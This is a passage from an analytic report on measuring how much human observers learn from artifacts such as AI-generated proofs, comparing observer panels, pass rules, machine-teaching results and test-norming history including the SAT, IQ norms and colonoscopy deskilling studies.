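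Enablement is not getting easier in Europe either, at least for inventions that are themselves AI systems. Marks & Clerk's *2026 EPO Guidelines* explains that applicants must describe mathematical methods and training data in enough detail for the skilled person to reproduce the invention without undue burden. These disclosures may need to be longer, even if AI helps people read them.

### An observer whom nobody tests

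The comparison with scoring artifacts fails because the skilled person is imaginary. Lawyers and expert witnesses argue about what an ordinary chemist could make from a drug patent, and an examiner, judge or jury decides. Nobody gives the patent to 50 such chemists and counts how many can make the compound, so the decision has no margin of error, and a real chemist's failure can't prove it wrong. The high school teachers who misjudged algebra problems could at least check their judgments against students' answers.

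Some lawyers want to keep the skilled person hypothetical. Gierse and colleagues set out the argument that this person belongs to a thought experiment, so an actual model's output has no place in it. This can make sense in patent law, where the standard also determines how much an inventor must contribute to deserve a monopoly. A legislature could reasonably raise the standard to prevent too many patents, even if ordinary chemists had not become more capable. A learnability score has no such purpose, and raising its observer's level without testing anyone would make it less accurate.

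Enablement also requires only that the reader be able to make and use the invention, not that they understand it. A chemist who follows a model's instructions and makes the right compound meets the test, even if neither the patent nor the model explains why the drug works.

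## Machine proofs in mathematics: checked by computer, understood by whom

A mathematician can use a theorem without understanding its proof, but in the past, whoever wrote the proof had nearly always understood it. AI has made exceptions possible. The most famous is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's AI, Claude, and released on 20 November 2026.

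The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It is the claim that all the function's non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2, which limits how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge also proved the corresponding statement for a related family, the Dirichlet L-functions.

Alpöge released the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis only as code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes about 17 million lines of code with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. A prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. At that point nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof.

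### What the computers checked

Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, which compares each step of a proof with a fixed set of logical rules. The day after the release, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed four things:

1. Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it. (Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the work behind it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.)
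2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found independently.
3. The code proves exactly that statement, not one that a changed definition has made trivial.
4. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accept the proof.

Only the first point depended on human understanding, and there people had to understand the statement, not the proof.

A proof checker certifies correctness, but it can't serve as the observer in a learnability score, because it makes no predictions and so has no loss that could fall. Checking 17 million lines does not change how it processes the next proof.

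A proof checker doesn't measure how much a reader can learn from a proof. For example, it would accept either of two proofs that $n^3-n$ is a multiple of 6 for every integer $n$. The first tries the six possible remainders of $n$ when divided by 6. The numbers 0 to 5 give 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6, and every other integer behaves like the one with the same remainder. The second rewrites the expression as $(n-1)n(n+1)$, a product of three consecutive integers, which must include an even number and a multiple of 3. Someone who has read the second proof is much better placed to guess that the product of any four consecutive integers is a multiple of 24.

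The check also covers only the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof (described in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A reader could study the written proof and learn an argument that no computer had checked. Alpöge's proof came without a written version, so it had no such mismatch at first, but anyone who now writes an explanation could introduce one.

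### Efforts to make the proof readable

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists two editions of it, one compact and one "readable". The table shows how long each version would take to read at one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year. The pace is invented to illustrate the scale.

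| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | about 47,000 hours (24 years) |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | about 830 hours (5 months) |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | about 211 hours (5 weeks) |

These hours measure length, not difficulty. The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one, yet many people would presumably learn more from it. Line counts can also make a proof look much harder to understand than it is. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. Reading those lines at ten seconds each would take about 36,000 hours, yet specialists have understood the original for decades. Alpöge expects his own argument to become massively simpler.

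An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into 14 components and summarizes it in three steps. In plainer terms:

1. Arithmetic puts a ceiling on certain sums over primes, which holds throughout long stretches of the number line.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would be incompatible with that ceiling, so there are none.
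3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either.

Mathematicians understand the last two steps well, but the first is difficult. Maier outlines the central idea of that step, which Alpöge credits to Claude. Stepanov's method, which mathematicians used to prove a similar theorem in another setting, relies on polynomials that vanish many times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this "multiplicity". The new proof imitates it with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The length of the chain grows like the square root of the length of the sum, so a sum of a million terms needs roughly a thousand lifts.

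Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has written a more detailed guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The second version, dated 22 November, runs to 265 pages. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality and two further estimates. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. For now, the guide explains the end of the argument much better than the hard part.

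Others have tried to reach wider audiences. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre for Thorne's talk on 1 December. Dunn (2026) had Anthropic's Fable 5.2 write an interactive introduction for lay readers, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, with a chapter on the proof. Yates (2026) discussed the result on BBC radio and in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

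Number theorists' early comments were mostly about the proof's breadth. Torres cites Filippo Nuccio's remark that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that, as of 24 November, the proof was too long, broad and rough for anyone to say whether it would yield ideas that people could use elsewhere.

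In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results on the day of the release by how "digested" they were. He put a human-readable proof about the Euler equations first, a rougher one about the Navier–Stokes equations second, and Alpöge's proof last. Machine proofs can become more digested over time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement about the same zeros.

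Nobody appears to have measured how much anyone has learned from Alpöge's proof. A full lecture theatre shows interest and a long guide shows hard work, but measuring learning would require testing people before and after they study the proof.

### Four readers and how to test them

An evaluator could test readers by asking them to predict the next step of the proof, reuse its method or explain it. The choice of task should depend on the reader.

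| Observer | What learning would mean | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist in analytic number theory | Predicting steps and extending the method | Pick the real next lemma from five plausible ones; adapt the method to a new case |
| Mathematician in another field | Recognizing where the method applies | Sort unfamiliar problems by whether the method could help |
| Graduate student | Following a simple case and explaining it | Work out a neighbouring case, then answer an examiner's questions |
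| Mathematician reading with AI help | Doing any of these without the tool | Study with the tool, then take the test unaided |

"Specialist" is a vague choice of observer for this proof. The hard part uses Galois representations, automorphic forms and Iwasawa theory, and many analytic number theorists work on none of these. One of them might predict nearly every lemma in the last two steps but do no better than guessing in the first. The score would then depend mostly on which lemmas the examiner picked. Alpöge himself has written that he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

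Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, suggested a promising exercise in reuse in October, with earlier proofs in mind. Gauss knew nine whole numbers $d$ for which the number system built from $\sqrt{-d}$ has unique factorization, the largest being 163, and Heegner proved in 1952 that there is no tenth. Tao invited people to take each recent argument about the zeros and, without using Heegner's method, work out how large a tenth number could be if it existed. Older work had given a limit of $e^{7000}$ and later $e^{55}$. Each attempt produces a number, so the results are easy to compare.

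However, Tao wanted AI to do the tedious calculations, so the person might contribute little to a good result. The exercise would also be too easy for Alpöge's proof. The generalized Riemann hypothesis implies a limit by itself, and anyone can apply the theorem without reading the proof. A better test would be to have the specialist extend the method to L-functions outside the Dirichlet family, which the proof does not cover.

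The same distinction matters for mathematicians in other fields. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without learning anything new. Tests should therefore give no credit for listing consequences of the theorem. Asking people to sort new problems by whether the method could help would be much more informative, but nobody can write the answer key yet because nobody knows where else the method works.

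One graduate student could start with Rubinstein's guide, which works out the simplest case in full, while another spends the same time on a standard textbook about the zeta function. Without this comparison, the first student's good result might come from learning the background rather than from the guide.

Examiners could judge the student's explanation by a standard from Sanderson's *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate* (2026). Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, wants more "motivated explanations", which make clear where each new idea comes from. A student who explains that the chain of lifts makes up for the missing multiplicity would meet this standard on that point, while one who only defines a theta lift would not. Sanderson accepts that such judgments are partly subjective and that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations", so a scorer would want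 at least two examiners to mark independently.

The mathematician with AI help is probably the most realistic of the four, since few people would try to work through millions of uncommented lines alone. Here too, the scorer should take the AI away before the test, which could be an hour explaining the proof at a blackboard.

AI can make checking a proof much faster without anyone learning the argument. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. Torres notes that within about eight hours, several people had reported problems that AI models helped them find. Someone who passes on such a report may not understand the draft or the objection.

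### Whose understanding the Fields medalists mean

Ten weeks earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted it on his blog. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. They see conceptual understanding as the primary goal and solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for it. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September.

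The medalists describe a series of audiences. Mathematicians study a new solution, discuss it and simplify it. Ideally, this leads to a textbook that any graduate student, or even an undergraduate, can use. Decades or centuries later, some of the ideas reach the whole population.

The medalists don't specify when in this process a proof counts as understood. If only a few specialists need to understand it, the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis arguably qualifies already. If students must be able to learn it from a textbook, hardly any recent proof qualifies, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Alpöge's proof doesn't yet meet either standard, although two weeks is very little time for the "long and arduous process" they have in mind.

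The declaration also concerns learning that no test on a finished proof would capture. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) gives the example of trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. He failed, but he noticed that repeatedly taking differences between successive powers leads to a constant. The cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 7, 19 and 37, which differ by 12 and 18, which differ by 6. When he met the topic at school, he understood it much better for having found the pattern himself.

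In a Mastodon post in September, Tao (2026) worried that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would contaminate the problem as a source of further advances. A proof could therefore score well for learnability while people learned less about the subject overall, because fewer of them were still working on the problem. This would be very hard to measure, because the natural comparison group would be mathematicians for whom the problem was still open, and there would be none once the proof was published.

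Gowers agrees with much of the declaration but objects to the idea that every mathematician should put understanding first. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while others have the opposite priorities. He thinks this mix has been good for the field.

### Using results before anyone understands them

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind defends the use of verified machine proofs. He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that understanding is "not canonical but relative". Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. For example, they build on the classification of finite simple groups, though it takes up thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. He sees verified machine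 proofs as an addition to mathematicians' existing toolkit.

The first days after Alpöge's release support Nguyen's argument. Volunteers quickly combined the proof with existing Lean code to obtain Robin's inequality,

$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \ln\ln n \quad \text{for all } n>5040,$$

where $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the divisors of $n$ and $\gamma\approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. Mathematicians already knew that this inequality was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Maier reports that the combined result passed a full computer check within two days, at a time when nobody could explain the whole proof.

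But the Riemann hypothesis is a fairly weak case for valuing a result on its own, because most mathematicians had believed it for decades. They wanted a proof largely for its method. Williams quotes Tao saying in March that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Nguyen's argument is stronger for results whose truth was in real doubt, and for users who need only the answer.

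In the second response, Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, agrees with the medalists that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers. Sanderson proposes giving motivated explanations the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had, even when only experts can appreciate them. A committee awarding this credit would have to decide which readers an explanation must work for, or it would probably reward whatever its own members found clear.

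## Combining several observers and updating them over time

A committee that rewards clear explanations of proofs could ask both students and specialists whether each explanation works. It would need a rule for deciding whether an explanation passes when the two groups disagree. After a few years, it would also have to decide whether the students it started with still resemble current students.

### Five pass rules applied to the same results

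Suppose scorers test $G$ groups of people. Group $g$ has a mean learning gain of $\bar d_g$ and makes up a share $w_g$ of the intended audience. Within the group, a share $s_g$ of people gain at least some minimum amount. The scorers could combine the groups in five ways:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Best observer | $\max_g \bar d_g$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_g \bar d_g$ |
| Weighted mean | $\sum_g w_g \bar d_g$ |
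| Share above a threshold | $\sum_g w_g s_g$ |
| Worst-off group | $\min_g \bar d_g$ |

In the invented results below, novices make up 70% of the audience, experts 10% and AI-assisted learners 20%. The AI-assisted learners study with a tool but take the test without it. Each cell gives the group's mean gain in percentage points, followed by the share of its members who gained at least ten points.

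| Artifact | Novices | Experts | AI-assisted learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full version of a proof | +20 (80%) | −4 (10%) | +16 (70%) |
| B: short version of the same proof | +2 (5%) | +30 (95%) | +13 (60%) |
| C: game strategy | +12 (40%) | +11 (60%) | +13 (55%) |
| D: circuit design | 0 (0%) | +18 (80%) | +4 (20%) |

An artifact passes if its score is at least ten points, except under the share rule, where it passes if at least half the audience gains ten points. The last column lists the groups whose mean gain from a passing artifact is below ten points.

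| Rule | A | B | C | D | Passes | Groups left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best observer | 20 | 30 | 13 | 18 | A, B, C, D | Experts (A), novices (B, D), AI-assisted (D) |
| Mean | 10.7 | 15 | 12 | 7.3 | A, B, C | Experts (A), novices (B) |
| Weighted mean | 16.8 | 7 | 12.1 | 2.6 | A, C | Experts (A) |
| Share above a threshold | 71% | 25% | 45% | 12% | A | Experts (A) |
| Worst-off group | −4 | 2 | 11 | 0 | C | None |

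No two rules pass the same set of artifacts. The weighted mean gives the experts very little weight, so their loss on artifact A lowers A's score by only 0.4 points. The worst-off-group rule rejects A because of that loss, although 80% of novices would have learned a good deal from A. It also passes C because a few novices who learn a lot raise their group's mean, even though 60% of novices gain less than ten points.

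The best-observer rule suits comparisons of AI with people at their strongest. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as the human baseline. It paid each of its 24 experts to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Adding experts to the panel can raise the standard for AI but not lower it. In a learnability test, a larger panel makes it easier for an artifact to pass, as with ARC-AGI-3's two-solver rule.

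The best result in a panel can easily look good by chance. Suppose an artifact teaches nobody anything, but people's measured gains vary by luck with a standard deviation of ten points. The highest gain would average 5.6 points in a panel of two and 15.4 in a panel of ten, which is enough for the artifact to pass.

The worst-off-group rule has the opposite weakness. If ten groups all truly gain 12 points, and each group's measured mean has a standard error of four, all ten means will reach the pass mark only about 2.5% of the time. Scorers who use this rule therefore need a few large groups, defined before they see any results.

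### What one lesson for everyone costs

Two of these rules also appear in machine teaching, the study of how to choose the best examples for a learner whose way of learning is known. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) considers a teacher who must give the same examples, $D$, to a mixed class. The teacher can minimize either of these quantities:

$$\max_\lambda R_\lambda(D)+\eta\, C(D)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_\lambda f(\lambda)\,R_\lambda(D)+\eta\, C(D).$$

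Here $R_\lambda(D)$ is how far learner $\lambda$ remains from the goal, $f(\lambda)$ is that learner's weight, $C(D)$ is the cost of the examples and $\eta$ is the importance of cost. The left expression uses the distance of the learner furthest from the goal, and the right expression uses the weighted average distance across learners.

Zhu, Liu and Lopes (2017), in *No Learner Left Behind*, worked out how many examples it takes to bring even the worst learner close enough to the goal. In their simplest case, the learners estimate an unknown number. They start with different guesses and treat their own guess as if it were worth $r$ examples. After $n$ examples, the starting guess still has a weight of $r/(n+r)$ in each learner's estimate. If the guesses originally covered a range of $\Delta$, the estimates now cover a range of $\Delta r/(n+r)$. Everyone can be within $e$ of the truth only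 if that range is no wider than $2e$, which gives

$$n \ge r\left(\frac{\Delta}{2e}-1\right).$$

Suppose the true number is 30, the guesses run from 0 to 60, each guess is worth four examples and the permitted error is 3. The class needs 36 examples. The number of learners does not appear in the formula, so a class of 1,000 with the same range of guesses also needs 36. Doubling the range to 120 raises the requirement to 76.

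A single learner needs only one example, because the teacher can exaggerate it to cancel out the learner's error. If the true value is 30, an example of −90 corrects a learner who starts at 60, since $(4\times 60-90)/5=30$. But the same example moves a learner who starts at 0 to −18, which is further from the truth. This resembles the expertise reversal effect.

Splitting the class avoids this conflict. In the example above, one well-chosen example can teach everyone whose guesses lie within 7.5 of each other. Splitting the class into eight sections would therefore reduce the number of examples the teacher needs from 36 to eight, one per section.

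Zhu and colleagues also simulated 1,000 learners who fitted a line to data with different degrees of caution. Teaching them all with one lesson took 45 examples, while teaching each one individually took 1,000 in total. The best split, into 12 groups, took only 12 examples. When the researchers assigned learners to groups at random, each group needed about as many examples as the whole class. Separate versions for "beginners" and "experts" will therefore help only if those labels match real differences in how people learn.

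These totals measure the teacher's effort. Each learner sees 45 examples in the undivided class but only one in the best split. *Iterative Classroom Teaching* (Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2018) examines this trade-off between the learners' workload and the teacher's effort. If an AI system writes the material, another version is easy to produce and people's time is scarcer. That favours more versions than the teacher's effort alone would justify, though people have to test each one.

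A teacher could also give up on some learners, which Zhu and colleagues call "ethically questionable" but say happens in practice. The share rule permits this too. If 95% of the learners in the number example start between 20 and 40, ignoring the other 5% shortens the lesson from 36 examples to ten. Pressure on a system to produce short explanations would strongly favor ignoring such learners.

The calculations assume that the teacher knows exactly how every learner learns, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim that real students are so simple. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how many examples a human class would need. They are still a good reason to expect that the number of examples needed in a single lesson for everyone depends more on how much the learners differ than on how many there are.

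*Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2019) concerns artificial learners that infer a goal from demonstrations. It recommends showing the whole class any demonstration that suits everyone, and teaching learners separately only when they need conflicting demonstrations.

Scorers can apply the same idea by judging a set of versions, $V$, and crediting each group with the version that teaches it most:

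$$\min_g\ \max_{v\in V}\ \bar d_g(v).$$

In the invented results, each version of the proof fails the worst-off-group rule on its own. Together they give novices 20 points, experts 30 and AI-assisted learners 16, so the pair passes with a score of 16, five points more than C. Some people will choose the wrong version, but if a fifth of novices read the short one, the novices' mean is still 16.4.

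Asking for several versions also makes a failure more informative. If a system writes five versions of the circuit design and novices learn from none of them, the difficulty probably lies in the idea or in what novices already know. With only one failed version, we couldn't tell whether the writing was the problem.

### Choosing observers for a purpose

The scorer still has to decide which groups to test. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluations of systems that people use with AI, records separately whether the evaluators are experts and whether they are intended users. A teacher who evaluates a tutoring system for students is an expert but not an intended user, while journalists who evaluate a tool for framing news stories are both experts and intended users. The scorer should likewise choose observers for a learnability score based on who will use what they learn.

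If the purpose is oversight, the observers should be the people who approve a system's artifacts, given only the time they actually have. Suppose a system produces 200 artifacts a day and four reviewers can each spend six hours reading. They have 7.2 minutes per artifact, or 3.6 minutes each if two of them must read every one. An artifact that takes an hour to understand might score very well in a test with no time limit, but these reviewers would be approving it without understanding it.

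If any reviewer can approve an artifact alone, scorers should apply the worst-off rule to individuals, because the reviewer who learns least could be the one who approves it. If all four must agree, the best-observer rule is easier to defend, because one reviewer who understands a dangerous artifact can block it.

This choice ties the score to whoever a company employs, so the company could pass more artifacts by hiring better reviewers. That would be a real improvement if those reviewers did the daily work, but misleading if the company tested its best researchers and left the approvals to contractors. Reporting rules could help expose such a mismatch. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires reports with a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them. For experts, it also requires their specific field and their education or experience.

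The best-observer rule suits cases where the reference humans are specialists who will extend a result. A new proof technique can be valuable even if only a few people understand it at first, because they can apply it to other problems and explain it to colleagues. Requiring two independent successes would reduce the role of luck. The specialists should have weeks instead of minutes to study the technique, and the test should ask them to do something new with it.

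Someone whose loan application an AI system has refused needs to learn why and what would change the decision, but doesn't need to know how the model works. The case for the worst-off-group rule is strongest when the observers are members of the public whom a system affects, because they didn't choose the system, and those who understand it least are probably also least able to challenge it.

Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring the range of human ability with a representative sample of adults, but such a sample could easily miss these people. If 2% of adults have applied for such a loan, a sample of 500 would include only about ten applicants. Scorers should recruit from the applicants and include those who struggle with the language or with reading. Any single text might fail one of these groups, which is another reason to allow several versions.

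### Four ways to update the panel

A panel that suited its purpose in 2026 may not suit it in 2030, because people's skills and tools change. A scorer could adopt any of four policies:

| Policy | What it detects | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed unaided panel | Artifacts becoming harder or easier for the same kind of person | Changes in the population's skills, and the benefit of better tutoring tools |
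| Unaided panel redrawn from the current population | Whether people today can learn from the artifacts | Whether a change in scores comes from the artifacts or the people |
| Panel with current tools | What people can do in practice | A decline in unaided skill |
| Unaided and assisted scores together | A widening gap between what people can do with and without tools | The reason for the gap |

A "fixed" panel can't consist of the same people for years, because they would learn from the artifacts they tested. Scorers would have to keep recruiting new people who matched the original panel's knowledge and skills.

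The following invented figures show how a decline could go unnoticed. Each year, scorers give people the same artifacts and record the share who pass a test about those artifacts.

| Panel | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, unaided | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Current population, unaided | 50% | 45% | 38% |
| Current population, with current tools | 60% | 72% | 85% |

The fixed panel's results stay stable because scorers select people with the skills of 2026. Scorers might not notice that people's unaided skills had declined until suitable people became harder to find, so they should record how many volunteers they turn away. The assisted panel's results appear to show great progress. If scorers raised the pass mark from 60% to 85% to keep up, the standard would look stricter, even though people had become less able to learn from the artifacts without help. As with patents, a more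 capable reference human could also let thinner explanations pass.

Reporting both scores would show the gap growing from 10 points to 47. Scorers would need further tests to find out whether people had lost skills, had never acquired them or had better tools. They would also have to decide in advance which score counts for which purpose, or a company could quote whichever was higher.

Better tutoring is a legitimate reason for the unaided score to rise, and the score did rise in some of the tutoring trials. If panel members study with whatever tools they normally use, the reference human will improve only when people improve.

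Medicine has an example of this kind of measurement. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with software that highlights possible polyps, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

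| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided results changed significantly between the phases before and after using the software. An assisted score alone would have made the inexperienced doctors look permanently better. But the study can't rule out a moderate change in unaided results in either direction, partly because three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

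Research in Poland suggests that doctors' unaided performance declined after they gained access to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after four centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The examinations weren't randomised, so differences in patients or season could explain some of the drop. Even so, a hospital that recorded only AI-assisted results could not have detected it.

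### Keeping scores comparable with anchor items

When both the panel and the artifacts change, raw scores don't show how much each change affected the results. Designers of school and admissions tests solve this with anchor items, questions that both the old and the new group answer. Performance on these items is used to estimate how the groups differ, so the remaining difference in scores can be attributed to the tests (Moses, 2025, *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*).

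A learnability scorer could keep a few old artifacts as anchors and have every new panel study them. Here is an invented example, with average test scores after study:

| Panel | Anchor artifacts | That year's new artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70% | 60% |
| 2030 | 60% | 55% |

If a point on the anchors corresponds to a point on the new artifacts, the 2030 artifacts are easier to learn from than the 2026 ones, even though scores on them were five points lower. The 2030 panel did ten points worse on the anchors, so the 2026 panel would have scored about 65% on the 2030 artifacts, five points more than it scored on the 2026 artifacts.

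The assumption that the points correspond is important, but nobody can test it directly because the 2026 panel never saw the 2030 artifacts. It is more plausible if the anchors resemble the new artifacts. Anchors also become less useful as people become familiar with them. A Go strategy that was strange in 2016 may now be widely taught, and a new panel that already knows it will seem better at learning than it is. Scorers should therefore keep the anchors private, test people on them before and after study, and replace a few at a time.

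Anchors can't make assisted and unaided scores interchangeable. According to Moses, test designers can treat two scores as equivalent only if the tests measure the same thing under the same conditions, including timing, instructions and any aids. An AI tool is an aid, and it may also change what the test measures. Scorers could still predict one score from the other, but the prediction might hold only for the group that supplied the data.

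The history of the SAT, the American college admissions test, shows what can go wrong with both constant updating and none. Dorans (2002), in *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions*, explains that from 1926 to 1939 the testers set the average to 500 at every sitting. A score of 500 therefore meant average for that sitting's group, so nobody could compare scores across years. In 1938 the test began running twice a year, which put candidates tested with a stronger group at a disadvantage. From 1941, the testers used shared questions to link new verbal tests to the April 1941 group, and the mathematics tests followed in 1942.

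The College Board kept the old scales until 1995, although the 10,654 people in the 1941 group were much more select than later candidates. By 1990 the average was around 425 on the verbal section and 475 on the mathematics section, though many people assumed both were 500. The Board then adopted a new reference group of more than a million students due to graduate in 1990. Diegmueller (1994) reported in Education Week that a verbal score of 420 would become 500.

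The change kept the candidates in the same order but affected how they saw themselves. Dorans notes that young women's old scores had suggested they were better at mathematics than at verbal reasoning, whereas their new scores suggested the opposite. Critics also wrongly accused the Board of making the test easier. To limit the confusion, the Board published conversion tables and marked the new scores with an "R" until 2001. A learnability scorer who changes panels could similarly publish the date of the change and report results from both panels for a year or two.

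### When new norms change who qualifies

Intelligence tests raise a harder problem, because people use the scores to decide who gets support. Test publishers set the average IQ at 100 for a sample of the population, the norm group. For most of the past century, Americans gained about three points a decade against old norms, a rise known as the Flynn effect. Publishers therefore test a new sample every 10 to 15 years and reset the average to 100 (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024, *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*). Someone whose ability hasn't changed then gets a lower score.

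*Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* (Kanaya and Ceci, 2018) describes the effect on American children in special education. In earlier research by Kanaya and colleagues, children with scores well below average lost about five points when schools retested them on a newly normed test, while children retested on the old norms gained less than one point. Many in the first group had scored between 70 and 75, so the drop took them below the usual cutoff of about 70 for intellectual disability. Significantly more of them received that diagnosis, which can bring extra support, although nothing suggested that their abilities had declined.

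Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo* reported the same pattern in national placements. The number of children with this diagnosis was lowest towards the end of a test's use and rose sharply when a new test replaced it. A child's chance of qualifying therefore depended partly on how old the test's norms were.

A change of norms matters less where the decision doesn't depend on a cutoff. Kanaya and Ceci also studied 109 children with a diagnosis of emotional disturbance, for which schools consider much more than IQ. The 25 who moved to the newest test lost an average of 7.6 IQ points, but their diagnoses did not change significantly more often than those of children who stayed on the same norms. By analogy, a new reference panel would be most likely to change the verdict on artifacts close to the pass mark, so scorers should test those artifacts on both panels.

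Adjusting old scores by formula is cheaper than testing a new sample, but the formula can go out of date too. For diagnosing intellectual disability, American guidelines recommend subtracting 0.3 points from an IQ score for each year since the test's norms were set. Courts have applied similar corrections in death penalty cases, because the Constitution forbids executing people with this disability. Winter and colleagues examined two studies in which adults and older teenagers took both an older test and the 2024 one. They found a rise of 1.2 points a decade, less than half the 3 points the formula assumes.

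If a person scores 73 on norms that are 16 years old, the standard correction lowers the score to 68.2, below a cutoff of 70, while a correction based on the newer estimate lowers it only to 71.1, which is above the cutoff. A learnability scorer who adjusted old results by a fixed amount each year could make the same kind of error. Testing people on a few anchor artifacts every year would measure the change directly.
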